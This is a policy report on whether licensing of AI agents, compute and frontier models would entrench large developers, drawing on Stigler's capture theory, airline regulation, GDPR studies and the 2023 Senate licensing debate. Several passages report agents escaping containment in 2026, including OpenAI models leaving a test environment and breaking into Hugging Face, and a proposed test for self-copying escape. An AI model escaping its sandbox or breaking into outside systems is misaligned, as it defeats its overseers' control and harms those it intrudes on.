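# Do large AI companies gain from licensing AI agents and computing power?

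## The charge and how to test it

AI agents are systems that take actions over many steps, such as running code or using websites, with little human direction. In the summer of 2026 several agents escaped the control of the companies running them, which gave new force to proposals to limit who may build, host or release them. The proposals include licences for developers, lists of approved agents, and identity checks on people who rent large amounts of computing power. Critics object that the largest AI developers and cloud providers would profit from such rules because they can afford to comply and younger competitors cannot. Economists and political scientists use the term regulatory capture for the general problem of regulation coming to serve the regulated industry instead of the public.

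In public debate, people tend to treat three questions as one: whether a company has an interest in a rule, whether it lobbied for the rule, and whether the danger is real. A company may stand to gain from a rule it never asked for. Even when it does ask for a rule that would be profitable, the danger may be real.

### The charge and the reply

The columnist Erick Erickson made one of the strongest cases for the charge in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026). He was criticizing a September 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, urged the leading developers to slow down together and asked Congress to require transparency and outside audits. Erickson argues that an audit is a fixed cost, which a large developer can absorb easily and a startup cannot. He says legal liability for harm would cost Anthropic real money because it grows with what a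 product does in the world, and that Amodei's essay did not mention product liability. He also argues that if Congress then tied federal approval to the size of a model, Anthropic would get approval and startups would not. David Sacks, President Trump's former "AI czar", warned the companies that insisting on their own framework would show they were making "just another bid for regulatory capture".

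The comparison of audits with liability is the strongest part of this argument because it depends on how costs are structured rather than on guesses about motives. The step about approval is weaker because a rule for very large models does not affect a startup that trains small ones. Erickson's conclusion therefore holds only for newcomers that want to build frontier models, or if lawmakers set the threshold too low.

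Hussain (2026), in *Who's afraid of 'rogue AI'?*, applies the charge to the reports of escaped agents, citing a *New York Post* investigation in which industry insiders accuse OpenAI and Anthropic of overselling them. Hussain reads the timing of the disclosures as a planned publicity campaign. The timing is poor evidence for that, since by the article's own chronology the company that the agents broke into disclosed the incident five days before OpenAI did. Hussain argues more convincingly that whoever defines "safety" also has power over costs, and that if the incumbents wrote the definition, costs would rise fastest for rivals, open-source projects and foreign entrants.

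Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, makes a scholarly version of the charge about technology law in general. Dickinson argues that statutes made for a single technology bring large benefits to a few firms and spread their costs thinly over everyone else, so those firms organise to shape the statutes and the public does not. Dickinson would rely instead on older, more general law, such as liability for harm, contract and fraud. But not everyone who fears capture wants less regulation. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks it foolish to claim that AI needs no rules, but would not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

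Those who take the danger seriously reply that talk of hype and capture has become a way to avoid the evidence. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, complains that many progressive critics of AI shrugged off the summer's reports as a perverse kind of marketing. Futrelle adds that some treated a researcher's angry public resignation from Anthropic as a stunt, without explaining how an attack on the company could advertise it. Companies and investors also make accusations of capture, and Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, question the sincerity of some of these because the accusers would themselves gain from lighter rules.

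Some of the dispute is only about the word "rogue", not about what happened. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) rejects the word as a misleading comparison with humans, but it also counts three major incidents in which agents got out of the software sandboxes meant to contain them.

### Rogue agents and the means of control

In this report, a rogue agent is an AI agent that acts outside the control of the people responsible for it, whether or not it has intentions of its own. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models were carrying out a task when they left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

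Proposals to control such agents apply to the computing power they run on, the identity they show to others, or their deployment.

Licensing computing power is attractive because capable models need many specialised chips, most of which sit in large data centres. A cloud provider knows which account is renting its chips and can cut that account off. This works less well against an agent that runs on stolen machines or on its developer's own hardware.

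A website cannot easily tell whether a visitor is an agent, or whose agent it is. A credential that ties each agent to a person or company would let the site turn away unknown agents and would give a victim someone to hold responsible. But a rogue agent has no reason to present an honest credential, so the scheme protects a site only if the site refuses everyone without one. The credential is then also a barrier to entry, a condition that a newcomer must meet before it can compete.

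Developers deploy a model when they release it or connect it to outside systems. A check before deployment can catch a fault while few people are exposed to it. But one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so a check at release would have come too late.

The legal instruments place quite different burdens on a newcomer. Licensing forbids an activity until an authority permits it, so the newcomer must spend money before it earns any, wait for a decision with no certain date, and risk refusal. Under registration, it only has to enter its name, system or activity on a list before starting work. This burden is light unless the registrar can refuse an entry or large customers deal only with companies on the list, in which case registration has much the same effect as licensing.

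Customer identification, or "know-your-customer", requires a provider to check who its customers are. An AI startup that rents computing power has to hand over some documents, but one that wants to sell it has to build and staff the whole checking system. The rule therefore affects competition among cloud providers more than competition among model developers. A disclosure duty requires a company to publish or report facts about itself, such as its safety plans or accidents, but doesn't require anyone's approval. A newcomer pays for the lawyers and engineers who write the documents, and risks a penalty if the documents turn out to be false.

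### Who holds the market in 2026

In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) name Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant builders of the general-purpose models that other companies base their products on. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimates that customers paid more than $37 billion for access to such models in 2025, three times as much as in 2024.

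Cloud computing is concentrated too. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) reports that three companies, which on the usual counts are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, hold about two-thirds of the world's capacity. It also cites research from MIT and Georgia Tech showing that closed models, whose developers keep the trained parameters private, account for roughly 80% of usage and 96% of revenue. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, may matter more than their small revenue suggests. Erickson reports that they trail the best closed models by about four months, and a free model that close behind limits what closed developers can charge.

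Licensing did not create this market. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) traced its concentration to production costs. Training a leading model is expensive, but serving each additional user costs little, so the average cost falls as the user base grows. They expected the market for the most advanced models to tend towards monopoly, with fierce competition among less advanced ones. They thought concentration could contribute to regulatory capture, but that a developer with few close rivals might also rush its releases less and spend more on safety.

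Incumbents can also exclude rivals without government regulation. According to Ramzanali and Wheeler, Anthropic cut off the coding startup Windsurf from its Claude models in 2025 after reports that OpenAI might buy the startup.

Building a frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so a compliance bill of a few million will rarely deter a rival from trying. The same bill could bankrupt a small company that adapts an open-weight model or sells an agent built on another company's model.

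### Why an industry might want to be regulated

The standard theory comes from the economist George Stigler, who wrote in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. He asked why an industry with enough influence to win favours from the state seldom asks for cash. He argued that a subsidy attracts newcomers, each of whom takes a share of it, while control over entry keeps them out. He predicted that every industry with enough political power would seek such control. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator, which had not let any new trunk airline start since the board's creation in 1938.

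Stigler also tested the idea. By the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, and the railways favoured tight limits because trucks were taking their short-haul traffic. Comparing 48 states, Stigler found looser limits where farms had more trucks, where the average railway haul was longer and where the roads were better. These three variables accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks. The limits therefore reflected the railways' interest, but also the farmers' interest and the public's concern for its roads.

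People who quote Stigler often leave out the limits he placed on his theory. He observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, and that regulators tend to favour them. Under the American oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8%. He also noted that public procedure takes time and money and gives powerful outsiders a say in the industry's affairs.

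A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the five core weaknesses of Stigler's article, and gives the famous sentence as the main example. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler did not use the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. The economist Sam Peltzman has offered a milder version of Stigler's claim, summarised by Conversable Economist (2022), in which a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms. For example, it is far easier for established drug companies than for small innovators to bear the cost of proving that a new medicine works, and the American banking reform of 2010 led many small banks to leave the business. Peltzman's version suits the AI dispute best because it allows both camps to be right about the same rule.

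Salop and Scheffman (1983) show in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that a firm can profit at once by raising a competitor's costs, because a rival with higher costs sells less and the market price goes up. By contrast, a firm that cuts its prices to ruin a competitor loses money until the competitor gives up. They note that a mandatory product standard may shut rivals out at almost no cost to the firm that benefits.

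Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. The dominant firm sells

x = D(p) − S(p, a),

where D(p) is what all customers buy at price p, S is what the fringe supplies, and a measures how far the dominant firm pushes its cost-raising strategy. A higher a makes the fringe supply less, so the dominant firm can sell its old output x at a higher price. The strategy is sure to pay if that price rises by more than the firm's own average cost. It pays best when customers have nowhere else to go. If they can turn to a foreign open-weight model beyond the rule's reach, the price can hardly rise, and the incumbent has bought itself a compliance department for nothing.

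Compliance work mostly raises fixed costs, which stay the same however much a firm sells. Hviid and Olczak (2016), in *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, show that raising these costs for rivals can also be profitable. When fixed costs rise, the market can support fewer firms, and a well-placed survivor may gain even if its own costs rise at least as much as its rivals'.

None of this explains why so many supporters of regulation are sincere. Bruce Yandle, an economist who reviewed proposed federal rules in the 1970s, was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared losing them. Yandle (1983), *Bootleggers and Baptists*, explains this as a coalition of groups that support the same rules for different reasons. Baptists support laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell liquor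 illegally, support the same laws because the closures remove their competition for a day.

Marc Andreessen, an investor with large holdings in technology startups, applied the bootleggers-and-Baptists comparison to AI regulation in 2023, as Fortune (2023) reported. Yandle later used it himself in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism* to discuss a call for licences by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. He conceded that Altman's motive might be altruistic and that nobody could know. Even if some supporters of a rule stand to profit from it, that is no evidence that the others are wrong about the harm it addresses. Coalitions against regulation are mixed too, with believers in open research and free competition joined by investors whose companies would have to pay to comply.

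### Two forms of capture

Stigler's airlines are a case of *exclusionary capture*, in which established firms obtain strict rules that keep competitors out. In *weakening capture*, firms obtain lighter, narrower or unenforced rules for themselves. Most accusations against AI companies concern exclusionary capture, but the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 worried more about weakening capture.

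Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews, none with people then employed by developers of general-purpose AI. Most interviewees worried that industry influence would produce rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, and thresholds raised so that fewer models would fall under the law. The sample is small and predates the incidents of 2026. The definition of capture that Wei and colleagues adopt has lasted better. It requires both a policy that harms the public interest and industry influence that brought the policy about. Lobbying for a good rule is therefore not capture, and neither is a bad rule that legislators thought up on their own. Most of the interviewees did not consider American AI policy captured at the time.

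The "morally binding" commitment that the heads of the largest AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 may be an example of the weakening form. Görgen (2026) writes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the document leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. One law can also take both forms, if it makes it hard for new companies to enter the market and requires little of those already in it.

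### An invented example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule requires every AI developer to run a compliance programme costing $5 million a year. That is 0.005% of revenue for a company with revenue of $100 billion, but 25% for one with revenue of $20 million, which is enough to keep most founders from starting. Suppose also that the small company's entry would reduce the large company's profit by $100 million a year. This loss can exceed the entrant's own sales, because a cheap rival forces the large company to cut its prices for all customers. If the rule keeps the entrant out, the large company avoids the $100 million loss and pays $5 million for compliance, so it gains $95 million a year. On average, the large company would benefit from the rule if it had more than a one in twenty chance of deterring the entrant.

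If the rule exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, the entrant pays nothing and enters. The large company loses the same $100 million it would have lost without any rule and also pays $5 million to comply, so the rule now hurts it instead of helping it. A third variant replaces the fixed programme with a cost of 0.1% of revenue for every company, as a crude stand-in for liability that grows with a company's business.

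| Rule | Large company pays | Small company pays | Does the entrant stay out? | Large company's result, compared with no rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million a year for everyone | $5 million | $5 million | Yes | Gains $95 million |
| Same, with companies under $500 million exempt | $5 million | Nothing | No | Loses $5 million |
| 0.1% of revenue for everyone | $100 million | $20,000 | No | Loses $100 million |

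One line in a bill can therefore decide whether the charge makes economic sense. An exemption does not fully protect small companies, because large customers may demand the same paperwork from exempt suppliers, and a threshold based on training computation will apply to a small company that trains a large model. The added cost at the $500 million threshold is mild, since a company that reaches it starts to pay 1% of its revenue.

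### Five questions

If there is exclusionary capture, the record should show incumbents asking, in private as well as in public, for a rule that mainly burdens their rivals. If there is weakening capture, it should show them supporting safety in public while working in private to reduce the duties a rule would impose. Five questions help distinguish these two kinds of capture from each other and from an honest attempt to deal with a danger.

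1. *Who asked for the rule, and who fought it?* Stigler's theory predicts incumbents among the sponsors. If they fought the rule and smaller companies did not, the exclusionary charge is in trouble. "The industry" is seldom a single party here: a chip maker, a cloud provider and a model developer can want three different laws.

2. *Whom does it bind?* The answer lies in the thresholds and exemptions, and a press release is a poor guide to either. A rule that binds only the largest developers may still reach smaller companies through the models they build on.

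3. *Is its cost fixed, or does it grow with size?* Audits, filings and legal staff are largely fixed costs. Liability and fees set as a share of revenue grow with the business. Delay deserves separate attention, since six months of waiting can kill a startup that could have paid the fee.

4. *Did private lobbying match public statements?* Letters to legislators, proposed amendments and spending on campaigns are better evidence of what a company wants than its chief executive's essays. A mismatch in either direction counts.

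5. *Do people without a stake support the claim of risk?* This is the only one of the five that bears on whether the danger is real, and it is harder to apply than it looks. Shares and salaries are obvious stakes, but grants can be stakes too: Sacks disputes the independence of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, on the ground that it has close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The same strictness has to apply to those who deny the risk, including companies that sell chips and investors who own startups. Where nobody is wholly disinterested, evidence that outsiders can check, such as the logs of an incident or a test they can repeat, is worth more than any witness.

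## What airline licensing and European privacy law did to competition

The example of the $5 million compliance programme assumed that a fixed cost would keep a newcomer out. We can compare it with some measured effects of two real laws. From 1938 to 1978, an airline needed a federal licence to fly scheduled passengers between American states. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't require a licence, but since 2018 it has imposed costs on companies that handle the personal data of people in Europe.

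### Forty years of airline licensing

Starting an airline was fairly easy in the early 1930s, and airmail subsidies drew many small companies into the business. Officials and airline executives complained of "destructive competition". *How Airline Markets Work...Or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2013) describes the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 as a success for the industry, which gained a protective system run by what became the Civil Aeronautics Board. The board controlled entry, fares, subsidies and mergers.

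The 16 "trunk" carriers that already flew the main national routes kept their rights automatically. Anyone else had to show that the "public convenience and necessity" required a new service. The board thought that preventing destructive competition served the public interest, so it could reject an applicant that was safe, solvent and offered low fares. Even a trunk carrier that wanted to fly a rival's route had to show that it would not harm the rival.

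Erickson correctly claimed in The Alpena News that the board never approved a new trunk carrier in 40 years, but other kinds of airlines did enter the market. During and after the Second World War, under political pressure, the board let in "local service" airlines to connect smaller towns, and mostly kept them off the trunk carriers' routes. As late as 1978, they accounted for less than 10% of domestic passenger miles. More than 150 "nonscheduled" airlines also started through a loophole, and they pioneered cheap coach seats. But no newcomer could build a national scheduled network. Traffic grew by around 15% a year between 1938 and 1977, while mergers cut the number of trunk carriers from 16 to 11. In 1958, 23 of the 100 largest city-to-city markets were effectively monopolies and another 57 effectively duopolies.

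The federal government regulated fares only on routes between states, so economists could compare them with unregulated fares within a state. In 1965 Michael Levine found that Pacific Southwest Airlines, which flew only within California, charged $11.43 between Los Angeles and San Francisco. The lowest fare from Boston to Washington, a route 59 miles longer, was $24.65. Theodore Keeler later built a cost model that predicted fares on the unregulated routes to within about 3%. He used it to estimate that regulated fares in 1968 were between 20% and nearly 100% above the competitive level, with the largest gaps generally on long routes. Congress's audit office, the GAO, reviewed Keeler's assumptions and methods in 1977 and found them generally valid.

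The high fares did not make the airlines especially profitable. Since they could not compete on price, they added flights and bought newer aircraft, and many of their seats flew empty. On the unregulated California routes in the early 1960s, airlines filled more than 71% of their seats, over 15 percentage points more than the trunk carriers did. When the board raised fares to restore profits, the airlines added still more flights and their costs rose again. Excluding newcomers meant passengers paid higher fares, but the incumbents lost much of their gain to the cost of competing with each other.

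Congress ended the controls on domestic entry and fares in 1978. Southwest, until then confined to Texas, expanded across state lines, and startups such as People Express entered the market in the early 1980s. Average fares fell, adjusted for inflation, but they had also fallen in earlier decades as jets cut costs, so deregulation doesn't explain the whole decline. A Transportation Research Board committee concluded in 1991 that the older airlines had kept considerable control over the use of airports they served. That control mattered more once they routed passengers through large hubs. The government also let many of them merge.

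Airlines sought the 1938 licensing law. Major airlines strongly opposed the 1978 deregulation bill because they feared free competition, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. Labour unions also opposed it because they feared nonunion workers.

### Web vendors and the GDPR

The GDPR became enforceable on 25 May 2018, two years after its passage. It requires companies to limit the personal data they process, protect it, and let people see, correct or erase it. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The largest possible fine therefore rises with a company's revenue, but legal advice and new paperwork are a greater burden for small companies.

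Websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertising space, count visitors and host videos. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) recorded the vendors on more than 27,000 popular websites. Software posing as a user in France visited the sites just before the deadline and again through the rest of 2018. Within a week of the deadline, the average number of vendors per site had fallen about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4.

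To see whether large vendors gained, they used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the standard measure of concentration in competition policy:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²,

where each s is one vendor's percentage share, here its share of all the links between websites and vendors. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. The index for all vendors rose from 146 to 171, or about 17%. That is like going from 68 equal vendors to 58, which is a clear change but nowhere near a monopoly. Some of the separate markets were far more concentrated to begin with.

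| Type of vendor | HHI before the deadline | One week after | Change after one week | Change by the end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 146 | 171 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | 1,936 | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | +3.8% | −3.6% |

Google and Facebook account for the early rise in the index, which would have fallen by 6% without them. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. The index rose by the same 25 points whether or not sites used a consent tool, although economists had expected consent pop-ups to favour familiar names. The websites' own choice of vendors seems to have mattered more, perhaps because a large vendor appeared to offer a better product or less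 legal risk. The $5 million example doesn't include this effect, in which the rule made customers cautious and they moved towards the incumbent.

The share of sites using Google's advertising platform also fell, from 62.8% to 57.2% in the first week, but Google's competitors lost more business.

By the end of 2018 the overall increase in concentration had disappeared. Among the four largest types of vendor, only advertising was still more concentrated than before the deadline, though some much smaller types, such as security, were too. Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group, because the law also changed how websites outside Europe behaved, and vendor use was already growing before the deadline. They therefore trust the first week's figures more than the later ones. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, which may explain why websites returned to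 their earlier practices. Regulators had criticised advertising vendors most. Steadier enforcement might have made the law's effect on the whole market last longer.

In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) followed more than 110,000 websites, including many obscure ones, from a year before the privacy law's deadline to six months after it, which let them account for existing trends. Google's share of the whole market rose by only about 0.3 percentage points, from 29.7%. It gained 1.4 points in analytics and 0.4 in advertising, but lost 1.1 in video and audio players. The less popular websites reduced their use of vendors the most.

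Peukert and colleagues found that the concentration index rose by 1.7%, about a tenth of the other estimate. Much of the difference arises because they treated all of Google's services as one firm, so their index started at 951, compared with 146 in the other study. In points, their index rose by 16 and the other by 25. Both studies therefore support a modest shift towards Google in 2018, but neither can show that it lasted.

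### The dispute over missing apps

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found a much larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps normally disappeared each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. About a third of all apps left the store around that time, and the number of new apps per quarter then fell by 47%.

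The departing apps had only about 3.3% of usage, so users lost little when they left. The fall in new apps matters more because developers can't tell in advance which app will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the number of new apps overall. Janßen and colleagues assume that the GDPR caused the whole decline in new apps, and estimate that the decline would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third.

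Kollnig and Binns dispute the cause in a reply published by the University of Oxford (2022). They argue that Google was removing old and low-quality apps at the time, on a scale it had not attempted before. The number of apps in the Play Store began to fall in late March 2018, almost two months before the deadline, and more than 116,000 disappeared in a single day. There was no similar collapse in Apple's store, although the same law applied to its developers.

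Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policies and thought they came too early or too late to explain the exits. They also pointed out that the departing apps had received few updates and were more likely to ask for sensitive data. But a Google purge of neglected and intrusive apps would produce the same pattern, so it can't show whether the privacy law or Google caused the exits. Their survey of 650 German developers is more direct evidence. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. These answers support the view that the law caused some exits, but not that it caused the loss of a third of the store's apps.

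The decline in new apps is stronger evidence of the GDPR's effect because it also happened at Apple, where Google's clean-up can't explain it. But entry had started to fall before the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues think developers were anticipating the new costs, though a crowded market could also have deterred them. The study doesn't separate large developers from small ones, so it is better evidence that the GDPR discouraged new products than that it entrenched big companies.

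### Effect and intent

Although the 2018 figures suggest that Google gained from the GDPR, the large American technology companies had lobbied heavily to weaken the draft. In 2013 a website called LobbyPlag showed that members of the European Parliament had copied passages from lobbying papers by Amazon, eBay and the American Chamber of Commerce into their amendments. The companies were attempting weakening capture. Where they failed, the stricter law gave some of them a larger share of a smaller market.

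A rule can therefore favour companies that opposed it, so an incumbent's gains are poor evidence of who wanted the rule. Companies can also change their minds. In 2019 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, called for more countries to adopt rules like the GDPR. By then Facebook had paid to comply, and its competitors elsewhere had not. That gave Facebook an interest in spreading the law, but does not show that it was behind the law in the first place.

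### What safety approval adds

Congress abolished only the economic half of airline regulation, though the case is often told as a warning against licensing of any kind. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept its power over safety, and Borenstein and Rose found little evidence that economic and safety regulation had affected each other much. The economic regulator asked whether the market needed another airline, and incumbents can always answer no. A newcomer can pass a safety regulator's test of whether an aircraft is fit to fly, however much its arrival hurts the other airlines.

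The history of drug regulation shows why a government might want such a test. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. It contained a toxic chemical used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts that Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The test was light at first, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had only 60 days to object. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, Congress extended this to 180 days and also required trials of effectiveness.

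Approval can also help new companies sell their products. Customers can't test a drug or inspect a plane themselves, so without a trusted check they have good reason to stay with well-known companies. An approved drug from an unknown company has passed the same test as one from a large company. The evidence for this benefit is thinner than the evidence on safety. *Certified Safe* notes that products under FDA regulation make up 20% of American consumer spending, but much of that is food, most of which needs no approval before sale. *Certified Safe* also credits the FAA's system with only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. A collision over Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, though the longer record remains very good.

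Aviation has since become a model for AI rules, including in a draft bill that leaked from Anthropic. The comparison is weakest on testing. *Certified Safe*, which favours an approval process for frontier models, lists among the unsolved problems how to write a complete set of safety requirements and how to design reliable experiments to test them. Without an agreed test, a regulator must rely on its own judgement, and established companies have the most staff and contacts to influence that judgement. AI licensing of that kind would resemble the old airline board's licensing more than aircraft certification.

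### Models that already cost vast sums

In the 1930s, airlines were cheap enough to start that licensing kept out most newcomers. With frontier AI models, cost is already a barrier. *Certified Safe* projected that training a single model would cost $1 billion by 2027, and paperwork on the scale of the GDPR would hardly change who can afford that. But a power to refuse licences could keep out even well-funded challengers, because they can't simply pay to get past it. It might exclude only two or three companies, but those would be the ones able to force the incumbents' prices down.

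The privacy studies are a better guide to the many small companies that adapt models or sell services built on them. Their customers may respond to an unclear law as websites did in 2018, by choosing the supplier with the largest legal department, even if the law requires no licence.

American law also kept foreign airlines off domestic routes, a protection that AI developers lack. A passenger flying from Boston to Washington could not choose a cheaper foreign airline, but an AI customer can use a foreign open-weight model.

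## The 2023 proposals to license the most capable models

In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chief executive Sam Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable AI models. For critics, this was the clearest example of an incumbent calling for a barrier to entry. Two years later, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval would be "disastrous".

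### What Altman asked for

At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked Altman for specific reforms (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Altman proposed an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. A model would have to pass safety tests before release, and independent experts would audit the results. One test he suggested would check whether a model could copy itself and escape onto outside computers as a rogue agent.

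Altman was less definite about which models should need a licence. He said a threshold based on computing power would be easiest, though the agency would have to change it as training methods improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model could do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He wanted a licensing agency for AI approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He did not think the models of 2023 needed one, so OpenAI's products at the time would probably not have required a licence.

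He also said repeatedly that the rules should spare small companies, independent researchers and open-source projects. He told Senator Peter Welch that "the regulatory pressure should be on us" and on Google and the few other leaders. He warned against a burden that OpenAI could handle and a smaller company could not, which is the mechanism in the $5 million example.

But the exemption Altman described depended on a model's capability, not its developer's size. A small company would need a licence as soon as its model crossed the threshold, so the exemption protected small developers only while they stayed well behind the leaders. Open-weight models would also cross a fixed threshold as they improved, and their developers would find a licence harder to comply with. If a company loses its licence, it can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that thousands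 of people have downloaded.

The other two witnesses disagreed with each other about licensing. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded AI companies, wanted a safety review like the one for new drugs. He also warned of regulatory capture, in which heavy burdens "keep out the little players" and achieve nothing else. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, and at first said no new agency was needed. IBM was far older than OpenAI, so the incumbents were not united behind licensing.

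Several senators raised the problem of regulatory capture themselves. Josh Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the companies they supervise, and suggested letting injured people sue instead. Altman replied that he thought people could already sue, and that clearer laws would be good. Richard Blumenthal warned that companies would "run circles" around an agency without its own scientists. When Kennedy asked who could run the agency, Altman turned down the job and offered to recommend people.

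### The case for licences on paper

Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made a much more detailed case in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Eight of the 24 authors listed an AI company or its research lab among their affiliations: four OpenAI, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere's research lab. A ninth had worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. The rest came mostly from universities and policy institutes. Three of the six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and another, Anton Korinek, also co-wrote the study of market concentration with Vipra. According to a note on the first page, neither the authors nor their employers necessarily endorse everything in the paper.

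Anderljung and colleagues argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a new model without warning, that developers can't reliably prevent misuse once a model is in use, and that models spread quickly. Meta meant to give LLaMA only to approved researchers, for example, but it was on public websites within a week of its announcement. The group concluded that governments needed safety standards, a duty on developers to register and report, and a way to enforce the standards.

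A licence lets the government stop a dangerous release beforehand, instead of fining a company after it has broken a rule. Anderljung and colleagues described a licence to deploy a model widely, similar to drug approval, and a possible further licence to develop one. They argued that a deployment licence might not be enough, because thieves can steal a model before its release and developers use new models internally first. The break-in at Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased model, supports their point about internal use.

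They considered licensing justified only for the riskiest activities, where other methods looked inadequate, and said that applying it to the models of 2023 could be excessive. They admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a law. They also assumed that training such a model would remain expensive. If millions of people could do it, they wrote, governments might do better to regulate how people use models and to defend against misuse.

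*Frontier AI Regulation* also warns that licensing could centralise power in the companies that hold licences, and that regulators who depend on private experts may come to favour the industry. It suggests countering these risks with subsidies for smaller developers, stronger powers against abuse of market dominance, and a waiting period before regulators take jobs in the industry. These measures would help with the cost of compliance but would do less to limit the power to refuse a licence. In the paper, Anderljung and colleagues conceded that tests for dangerous abilities were still at an early stage, so refusals would have rested on uncertain evidence.

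The warning about shutting out rivals is only weak evidence that OpenAI did not intend to do so. A company with that aim would be unlikely to want its staff to publish such a warning, but OpenAI gave up nothing by it, and the paper left the design of the safeguards to others.

In 2023, Microsoft asked for licensing of data centres as well as models, but Anthropic asked for registration, a milder requirement than licensing. In its June comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, Anthropic proposed that developers confidentially register large training runs with the government before starting them, and that outside experts test the models.

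### Ng and LeCun against Hinton

That autumn, well-known researchers argued publicly over the accusation of capture. According to Business Insider, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review that the biggest technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction, hoping to trigger strict regulation. Ng warned that this fear could lead to licensing, which would hold back innovation, according to Best of AI's *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are lying about the risks* (2023).

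In a post of 29 October 2023, reproduced by DailyAI, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting regulatory capture. LeCun feared that rules would destroy open-source AI and leave a few companies in control of what everyone reads and sees. He said Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with whom he had pioneered modern AI, were giving ammunition to the lobbyists, but he did not accuse them of seeking profit, so in Yandle's terms he was calling them Baptists.

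The charge applies to some of the three executives more than others. Altman had publicly asked for licences, but Anthropic asked only for registration and testing in its comments to the NTIA. LeCun accused Anthropic again in 2025.

Both accusers had interests of their own. Ng ran a fund that starts AI companies. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* noted that Meta relied on releasing its models openly. A licence that made open release difficult would have hurt Meta, itself one of the world's largest companies. By December, The Star's *AI’s future could be ‘open-source’ or closed* (2023) was reporting that technology leaders on both sides were lobbying hard for rules that suited them.

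OpenAI's commercial interest in secrecy was also publicly known. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, had said that open-sourcing very powerful AI would be unwise, but that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

Hinton wrote in reply to Ng that his departure from Google did not fit the idea of a conspiracy by big technology companies, since he had left to speak freely about the threat to human existence, Business Insider reported. He later qualified this in an interview with Zhao (2025), saying he had always planned to retire at 75 and had timed his exit so that he could talk to the press. That makes his departure less of a sacrifice, but he still had no employer who would gain from the warning. VentureBeat placed Bengio, a university professor, on Hinton's side.

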